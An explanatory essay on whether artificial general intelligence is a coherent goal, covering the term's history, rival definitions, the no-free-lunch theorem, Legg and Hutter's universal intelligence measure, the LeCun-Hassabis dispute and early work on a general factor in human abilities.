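# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Coherent Goal?

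## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and how could the idea fail to make sense?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities that, on most accounts, matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The term contrasts with narrow AI, which means programs that do one job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies say they are building AGI. But researchers have never agreed on what would count as success, and many doubt that AGI is possible or that the term describes a single thing.

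### From thinking machines to a corporate goal

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that calling this a conjecture spared them from defending it or defining its terms. Researchers remained optimistic for years afterwards. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon named one of their programs the General Problem Solver, and in 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

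By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the task, and funding agencies began to press for applications. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' rules, but disappeared again at the end of the decade. Most researchers in the 1990s worked on separate problems with checkable results, such as speech recognition, and avoided grand claims. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who still made them, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that if you talked about real thinking machines "people thought you were a nutcase".

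The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He used the term for machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. His definition combines a comparison with humans, an ability to acquire knowledge, and usefulness at work, and later authors have built rival definitions on each of these.

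Gubrud's phrase did not spread. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel explains why they preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and it implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed an unfair description of the chess computer Deep Blue. "General" also recalled psychology's general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension that summarises much of the shared variation in people's test scores. Goertzel acknowledged that the name was flawed, because no real system would ever be totally general and nobody had a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" meant.

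Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that its long-term aim is "to solve intelligence" by developing the more general systems known as AGI. OpenAI's founders wrote of "human-level AI" in their launch statement of December 2015, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, but the company's 2018 charter uses "AGI". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, in April 2025, both with AGI among their stated purposes. The term still has no agreed meaning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", as Hanna and Bender report in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). When the president of OpenAI and the head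 of Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Three families of definition

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use two questions to distinguish definitions of artificial general intelligence. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks that humans can do, or only the important tasks that humans can do.

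Most definitions of AGI are based on the breadth of human thought, the ability to learn, or the ability to do work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use breadth, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency ...". The AI researcher François Chollet focuses on learning. His definition, included in a 2026 list of rival definitions by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, is "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

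Two further proposals are the most extreme. Universal intelligence, a formal measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages a system's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

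| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Cognitive tasks within an educated adult's range |
| Chollet | Learn | New tasks, with humans as the yardstick |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Human work with economic value |
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Every computable environment |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Human tasks, plus useful ones beyond them |

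A bright ten-year-old would rate very differently under different definitions. She picks up new skills quickly from little practice, so she does well by a definition based on learning. But she lacks a well-educated adult's range and would outperform hardly anyone at most paid work. Conversely, one could imagine software that did most office jobs better than people but learned nothing after its release.

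Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied the same exercise to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities or on the efficiency of learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definition because data were lacking on whether AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but the pattern is what we would expect from the table.

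Definitions within the same family also differ in smaller ways. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, while researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of their definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the DeepMind researchers gave no reason for leaving them out. Some authors also require human-like inner processes or consciousness, while others consider only results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each choice rests on a judgement about what is worth building. OpenAI's wording, for example, treats work outside the economy as less valuable.

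### How capable, and at how many things

Many disputes about AGI conflate how intelligent a system is with how general its intelligence is, a distinction Goertzel already made when he explained the term. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, could attempt almost any topic but were good at few. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites more exact definitions, in which "generality" refers to the distribution of tasks that an agent can solve and "capability" to the level of difficulty it reaches on average.

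Popular definitions of AGI specify both how broad a system's abilities must be ("general") and how strong they must be ("human-level"), so people can contradict each other without disagreeing about any machine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with the early language models, because the list of things one could ask of them was open-ended. He also observes that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. People who use the term that way will say AGI is still some way off, and they and Agüera y Arcas can both be right.

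Breadth is the harder dimension to define. A calculator can solve an unlimited number of different sums, and we call it narrow only because we count them all as one kind of task. Any measure of generality needs a way of grouping tasks, and few of the short definitions include one.

### Five complaints that sound alike

Critics who call AGI incoherent, or a myth, may mean any of five things, and each would need a different remedy.

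The term could be ambiguous, as "bank" is. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare three company definitions. Microsoft defines AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, Google as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier", but much of their complaint is about ambiguity, since they argue that the definitions vary in ways that suit whoever offers them. Writers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

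Vagueness is a separate matter, because it can remain after a speaker has settled on one meaning. For example, it is unclear how much work counts as "most" work. Fletcher and Vu Khan also ask whether the human standard is the best person at each task, an average person, a random person or humanity as a whole.

A third possibility is that the definition is clear but nothing could satisfy it. The term "perpetual-motion machine" is like this, because physics rules out such a machine. Goldfeder and colleagues raise this kind of objection to definitions that cover every computable task. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning or search method beats another when results are averaged equally over all possible problems.

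The term might also fail to name one real capacity. People used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covered two different minerals. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, a machine could still do every task on someone's list, but it would do so through many separate abilities, and we could infer little about the rest from progress on one.

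The last objection is that humans are an arbitrary standard. Goertzel himself told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". An arbitrary standard can still be useful, as horsepower was to engineers even though it was based on a draught horse. The bigger concern is that measuring AI against humans may lead researchers to pursue the wrong goal.

A definition that avoids the charge of impossibility by narrowing its scope to human tasks is open to the charge of arbitrariness. Goldfeder and colleagues make both charges. They call the wide definitions infeasible and the human-centred ones inconsistent, because a standard restricted to human abilities is not general. To the objection that this is only semantics, they reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its end goal. They may be right, but this shows only that "general" is a misleading label. It does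 not show that a machine with the range of an educated adult is impossible or self-contradictory, and the existence of educated adults shows that such a range of abilities is possible.

Critics also sometimes make too much of vagueness, since a vague goal can still make sense. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are bald, others are not, and it is sensible to look for a treatment for baldness. Health is a closer parallel. It has no sharp boundary and it combines many things, so there may be no definite answer to whether a marathon runner with asthma is healthier than an office worker with perfect lungs and bad knees. The concept also mixes description with approval. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues class both health and intelligence among them. Medicine still pursues health, mostly through narrower measures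 such as blood pressure.

Vagueness does cause problems once systems get close to AGI. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, one could point at it and everyone would look in roughly the right direction, but today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. She adds that the differences between definitions might have mattered little if machines had improved evenly, because one system would then have met them all at about the same time. Instead, machines are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so different definitions could be met years apart.

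### A concept that people fight over

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to expect that, for certain words, researchers will not simply agree on a meaning. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he examined terms such as "art" and "democracy", which people argue about endlessly without, he thought, being confused.

Gallie's model is an imaginary sport, something like skittles. The game has no points or judges, and "the champions" are whichever team plays it best. One team bowls for speed, others for direction or spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. Gallie drew five conditions from the example. The concept must credit some valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank the importance of those parts in rival ways without absurdity. New circumstances must be able to change what counts as doing it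 well. Finally, each side must know that others contest its usage, and must use the word against them.

Gallie considered the objection that the teams may be playing different games, which would make the word ambiguous and their dispute a confusion. He answered that they are playing the same game if all their styles descend from an exemplar, a past team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play.

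Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's account of contested concepts to AGI and finds a partial fit. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many components, people keep revising it in light of new cases, and the rival parties know that they are rivals. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they share an exemplar. The human mind is the natural candidate, and it works well enough for people who argue over which human abilities matter most, but badly for Legg and Hutter, who deliberately looked beyond humans, and for Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general at all. So AGI looks contested in Gallie's sense among the human-centred definitions, but the difference between those definitions and the others looks closer to plain ambiguity.

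Pennanen (2021) judges in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie's thesis and its reception, that attempts to make a firm case that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Gallie also had sincere disputants in mind, whereas billions of dollars now depend on who may say "AGI". Still, his theory predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the argument, and the response to a 2023 report supports this. When a Microsoft team reported "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4, Aguilera Briones recalls, critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted.

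Each of the five charges calls for different evidence. The dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, and attempts to attach a scored test to a definition show how far the vagueness can be reduced. The charge that AGI names no single capacity depends on whether people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and on whether AI systems' scores do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell presses this charge and also questions the tests themselves. Chollet's work is the best test of the human standard, because he keeps humans as the benchmark but rejects skill as the measure. How much all this matters for research, contracts, forecasts and arguments about risk depends on which charges hold up. Impossibility has to come first, because if no mind could be general, including the human mind, there would be little point in asking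 how to define or test for an artificial one.

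## Is any mind general, including the human one?

The best-known mathematical argument against general intelligence relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. Critics use it against the widest definitions of AGI, and some have argued from it that no mind is general, including the human one. The theorem is sound and easy to prove, but people dispute its assumption about which problems a mind is likely to meet.

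### The theorem in a small case

Suppose a forager finds three kinds of berry, red, blue and white, and wants to know which are safe to eat. A rule labels each kind safe or unsafe, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. She tries a red berry and a blue one, and both turn out to be safe. Only two rules fit these results, and they differ on whether white berries are safe. Whichever way she guesses about the white berry, she is right under exactly one of them. If the blue berry had made her ill instead, two rules would still remain, one for each answer.

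*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by the same counting. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these rules give each possible label, a share of 1/k. In the berry example, k is 2, so the share is half. More data reduces the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules are still split equally among the possible labels for each unseen input.

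Prediction methods match in their full distribution of errors as well as in their average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of predicting. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A method that predicts tomorrow will resemble today therefore has the same record across the eight histories as one that predicts the opposite.

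If all methods perform equally well on average across all problems, a mind that does well on some must do correspondingly badly on others, so every mind is specialized rather than general. François Chollet drew this conclusion in a 2017 essay.

### Problems in a world with patterns

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI. He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes all methods equally good on average only if every possible problem is equally likely. The real world has regularities, so a coin that has landed heads a million times is more likely to land heads again. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and summarized it as the claim that you "can't outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimization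 problem". Aaronson thought it a poor basis for claims about the limits of AI.

The berries show how much depends on the assumption. Suppose now that simpler rules are likelier, and measure a rule's simplicity by the number of bits it takes to write down. "All safe" and "all poisonous" take two bits each. The other six rules each make one kind of berry the exception, and take four. If each extra bit halves a rule's weight, the two simple rules weigh 1/4 each and the others 1/16. After a safe red berry and a safe blue one, the forager faces these odds:

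| Rule still possible | White berry | Chance if all rules are equally likely | Chance if simpler rules are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds are safe | Safe | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Only red and blue are safe | Poisonous | 1/2 | 1/5 |

She should guess that the white berry is safe, and she will be right four times in five. If red and blue had differed, both surviving rules would contain an exception and she would have even odds. Over all eight rules, with these weights, a forager who expects the third berry to match the first two (and tosses a coin when they differ) is right about 71% of the time. One who expects a mismatch is right about 29% of the time. With equal weights, both are right 50% of the time.

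Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all rules equally amounts to assuming that past examples never carry any information about new ones. They therefore reject the view, held by some defenders of the theorem, that equal weighting is the neutral choice because it favours no rule in advance. On their account, the theorem proves that all learners tie in a universe where learning is impossible. Anyone who wants to apply the result to our universe must justify the assumption behind equal weighting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no justification in Wolpert's work.

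In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he never meant to advocate weighting all problems equally, which he treats as a mathematical tool. He argues that a method succeeds only to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. We can't work out which method suits real problems just from knowing that they are unevenly distributed. This is a fair reply, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) supports it, noting that the methods still perform equally well on average under some uneven distributions.

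Experience cannot supply the missing justification from scratch either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning what kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. In their toy model of evolution, each creature in a huge population has a fixed rule for responding to inputs, and every day the creatures that respond wrongly to that day's input die. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection therefore needs an initial bias, which it probably had on Earth because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

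The reply to the no-free-lunch argument needs a factual premise, that the world's regularities are the kind that minds and machines tend to find. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, and most of the labels shrank well below their original size. Random labels can't be usefully compressed. They also took networks designed for photographs and fed them tables of figures on advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. Language models were more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, even before training, when their internal settings were random. If very different problems tend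 to have simple solutions, one learner biased towards simplicity can do well at many of them.

A weaker theorem still holds without any assumption about which problems are likely. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, any fixed method of getting from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another method does well. This means that no learner is universal, from which *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) infers that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks, and that specifying one gives up the claim to universality. Both points are correct, but they do little to show that AGI is an incoherent goal. The strength of a bridge is also relative to the loads it will have to bear, and engineers can still say which of two bridges is stronger.

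Yudkowsky similarly compares machines that predict coin flips, each of which does well in a wider range of patterned worlds than the one before. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one bent coin and poor for most others. A better one uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, comes close to 73% for the bent coin within a couple of hundred flips, and works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it ignores the order of the flips. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealised method, which no computer can run, that considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives the shorter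 ones more weight.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter built the same preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn each part of the phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

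Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment, μ, is whatever sends the observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a simulated planet. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, as with the berries. The weighted total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

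A made-up example shows how the formula rewards breadth. Suppose a chess program earns the full reward of 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2^(−20), or about one millionth. An agent that earns only 0.1 in a single 10-bit environment scores about a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers intervened.

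The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to this measure because the weights are unequal, as they must be over infinitely many environments. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the formula does not require an equal division. Environments with short programs carry most of the weight, and what an agent learns in one environment can help it in another.

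A perfect score is out of reach for a different reason, which is that no computer can run AIXI, the agent that would achieve it. AIXI weighs every program that could be generating its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score in a version of the measure that discounts distant rewards. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in a table. The table would be impractically large, but the proof shows that a near-perfect score involves no contradiction.

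The reference machine is a worse problem for the measure, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a short word for "only the white one is poisonous" and a long phrase for "all safe", the forager's odds would reverse. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, as a straight line would. But a cubic formula also fits (in arithmetic that wraps round at 19), and it sends 0 to 9. The cubic can't be dismissed as coming from a larger, more flexible family of formulas, because it also belongs to a family of 361 members, the same size as the family of straight lines. We prefer the straight line because we already think in terms that make it short to describe.

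The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction in the long run. Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act. They describe an environment in which one first move leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to none. On a suitable reference machine, this environment gets a weight of 0.999. Any agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001, regardless of what else it can do. They can push AIXI's score as close to zero as they like by making its first move the losing one. There is also a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

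AIXI can also fail if its initial expectations come from a badly chosen universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" version that gives great weight to a world where all rewards stop forever once the agent departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields tolerable rewards, the agent never departs from it, and so never learns that the rewards would have continued.

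Leike and Hutter conclude that a Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude them. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the agents' ranking, although they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter's result does not refute that expectation, but it does mean that the formula cannot prove one agent more intelligent than another regardless of the reference machine.

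In more recent work, Ebtekar, Hutter and colleagues judge a program's length from the standpoint of someone who can already use all the information at hand. "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description for a reader who owns the play. They prove that, from such a standpoint, a rival method can predict better than Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. The theorem is about prediction, so it does not repair the ranking of agents that act. But it makes precise Yudkowsky's informal claim that some methods are more general than others relative to the world we are in and what we already know about it.

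### LeCun and Hassabis

Legg and Hutter doubted that humans would score especially well on their measure, because much of the brain is devoted to input from human sense organs and is therefore "quite specialised". Yann LeCun also called human intelligence "quite specialised" in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He said that "artificial general intelligence" was therefore a misnomer, and his group at Meta used the term "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

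The point became a public quarrel that December, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that our impression that we are general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said humans play badly because good play means exploring a large tree of possible moves, and we lack the speed and memory to do so.

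Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning, but said that a general architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", because it approximates a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. He counted human brains and today's large AI models as general in this sense. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

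Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, write that people call humans general for either of two reasons. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans as a species can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues regard both reasons as circular, because each defines generality by the range of human abilities and then concludes that humans are general.

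They argue that the range of human abilities reflects what our ancestors needed. Bats navigate by echolocation far better than we can. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a program on an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans. They also appeal to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Activities that people find effortless because evolution equipped us for them, such as walking, have been very hard to program, while some that people find hard, such as chess, have been much easier.

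They reply to Hassabis's point about Turing machines that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant to humans, whose memory, time and attention are finite. A human can therefore handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

### Does falling short of universal make humans narrow?

Hassabis's distinction is sound, but he overreaches in the argument he added to it. Being able to run any program doesn't make a system able to find the right one. A home computer from the 1980s also approximates a Turing machine, and nobody would call it a general intelligence.

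A single computable learner also cannot learn everything computable, even with unlimited time. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting string is computable, and the first program gets every symbol of it wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related results by the philosopher Gordon Belot, in which for every such learner there is another that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because no computer can run it.

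Humans are not universal, and neither is any machine that anyone could build, but that does not make "general" the wrong word for humans. We call a shop a general store because it sells many unrelated kinds of goods, unlike a shoe shop, even though it does not sell everything. Hassabis is using "general" in the same way.

The remark about a tiny sliver of possible problems relies on the same counting as the no-free-lunch theorem. Nine yes-or-no facts can be combined in 512 ways, so there are 2^512 possible rules for assigning a yes or a no to each combination. That is about 10^154, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, and no mind could learn one except by memorising it case by case. By this standard a human, an octopus and a pocket calculator all cover practically nothing, so it is no help in judging which of them is narrow.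 When the patternless problems are left out, the three differ in how much they cover. Yudkowsky observes that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, although neither species evolved to do so.

Chess also fails to support Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that human intelligence isn't general. Computers beat Carlsen, which shows a limit on how well humans play, but humans could have that limit and still be able to learn any number of other tasks. If anything, chess counts against their claim that humans adapt only within the range of tasks they evolved for. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on chess, yet most children can learn it in an afternoon.

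A good answer on LeCun's side is that humans invented chess, and were bound to invent games that human minds can play. The same is true of many of the achievements Hassabis lists. If we judge our generality by activities we designed for ourselves, we will do well. But this explains only some human achievements. Nobody designed the behaviour of electrons or the orbits of the planets to suit human minds, and people learned to predict both. Echolocation is an odd example for the same reason. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues, and people built sonar to detect submarines they could not hear.

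Researchers disagree about whether to count tools when judging how general humans are. An unaided human has a small working memory and can't search a chess tree as a computer can, but one with pencil, paper, colleagues and a computer can do far more. The limits LeCun describes are therefore severe for the unaided brain but much looser, though still finite, for people as they live and work. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly judge humans without their tools, while Hassabis, who cites airliners as an example, judges them with everything their civilisation has built.

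"Specialised" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that a mind starts out with strong expectations, or that it can't learn anything else. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the part of the brain that controls movement, which clearly expects a human body. It could be like the machine that always gives an estimate of 73%, or like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73% but can adapt. After a thousand more flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate would be down to about 13% and still falling. Moravec's paradox is evidence of strong starting expectations, since it shows that evolution made walking and seeing almost effortless for us, but it isn't evidence that we can't learn other skills. The limit on how well we can search chess trees is a better example of something we can't learn to overcome, though a mind could have a fair number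 of such limits and still be very broad.

LeCun and his colleagues do establish that the range of human abilities has no special standing. Our sense of which tasks are hard is a poor guide to which are hard for a machine, and humans lack some useful abilities. These are good reasons not to treat the human level as the highest possible intelligence. But humans can still learn a broad range of tasks in a world with patterns, so human-centred definitions of AGI do not set an impossible goal.

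*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) accepts that humans have general intelligence but contends that AGI is impossible, because the systems one would have to model to produce it "are of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model". Opponents commonly reply that brains are physical and physical systems are computable. Legg and Hutter made a version of this reply in 2007, writing that standard physics, including quantum theory and chaos, contains no law that a computer could not simulate in principle. This leaves open whether a simulation would ever be practical. But the argument against AGI is weaker where it assumes that engineers need a mathematical model of a mind before they can produce one. Evolution produced minds without a model, and engineers who train a neural network specify a procedure for learning without needing equations for what the network will learn.

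### Do specialists beat generalists?

Even if a general machine is possible, it might not be worth building. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists. In ecology, a generalist organism has traits for various environments but never the ideal set for any one of them. In markets, firms that fall below the competitive standard disappear. In machine learning, training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its limited capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was designed and trained only to predict the shapes of proteins and made dramatic gains at it. They say a system that also had to fold laundry would be unlikely to match it.

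A specialist's advantage can come from information or from capacity. A machine that knows in advance that a coin lands heads 73% of the time beats Laplace's rule on the first flip, but after a few hundred flips the two are nearly level. Ebtekar and colleagues generalise this with a theorem that a specialist's lead over their ideal predictor can't exceed the information its code already contains about the data. So we should expect specialists to keep their lead where data are scarce and expert knowledge is rich, and to lose much of it where data are plentiful. Capacity can matter because a small model that has to store facts about both proteins and laundry may run out of room, but a larger one need not, and the two tasks may have something in common.

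In the history of the field, methods with weaker built-in assumptions have mostly done better. Image recognition programs once relied on features that experts designed by hand. Convolutional networks, which assume little more than that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, greatly outperformed them. Ebtekar and colleagues note that methods with still less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend, noting that a single type of network, the transformer, can now perform several tasks that once needed separate algorithms.

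Goldfeder and colleagues accept this history but say it concerns a different matter. They argue that even if designers need to know less and less about proteins, a system will still be better at predicting how they fold if it specializes in them. The distinction is legitimate, because systems can share an architecture without being the same model, and a transformer can be trained only on proteins.

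By 2026, however, people were using the same general-purpose model to write software, work on mathematics and draft letters. Ebtekar and colleagues, writing that September, describe generalist models at work on "increasingly arbitrary tasks". This counts against the argument from markets, in which Goldfeder and colleagues predict that users will favour the models that best fit their domain. In much of the work that involves language and code, users have chosen generalists. Cost may be part of the reason. A developer can spread the expense of one general model over millions of users, and so can afford to make it far larger than any specialist model that a single trade would pay for. A generalist species has no such advantage, because it has to live on the same food supply as its rivals.

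They also concede much of their claim by allowing that a system that folds both proteins and laundry could match the protein specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, for instance by sending each query to a dedicated part. Some large models already do something like this, and they cite these models as support. But a model with specialised parts is still a single system that does both jobs, and they describe the human brain in roughly this way. If that counts as specialisation, a system can be both a specialist and a generalist.

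A narrower claim is still quite plausible, namely that a system trained for one task should usually do that task at least as well as a system trained for many on the same budget. Testing this would require building both systems and comparing them on the specialist's task. AlphaFold's record doesn't provide that comparison, because the programs it outperformed were also specialists in protein structure.

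## Is general intelligence in humans one capacity or many?

People can learn a wide range of tasks, from algebra to map-reading. They might do this with one general capacity or with many separate abilities. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century, mostly on the evidence of test scores. The debate matters for AGI because critics such as Gopnik deny that there is any single capacity for engineers to reproduce.

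### From school marks to a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of how children's abilities are related. At a boys' preparatory school, he collected exam results in four subjects and a ranking in music, and he tested how finely each boy could distinguish similar tones. He then calculated a correlation for each pair of measures, a number that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

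| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

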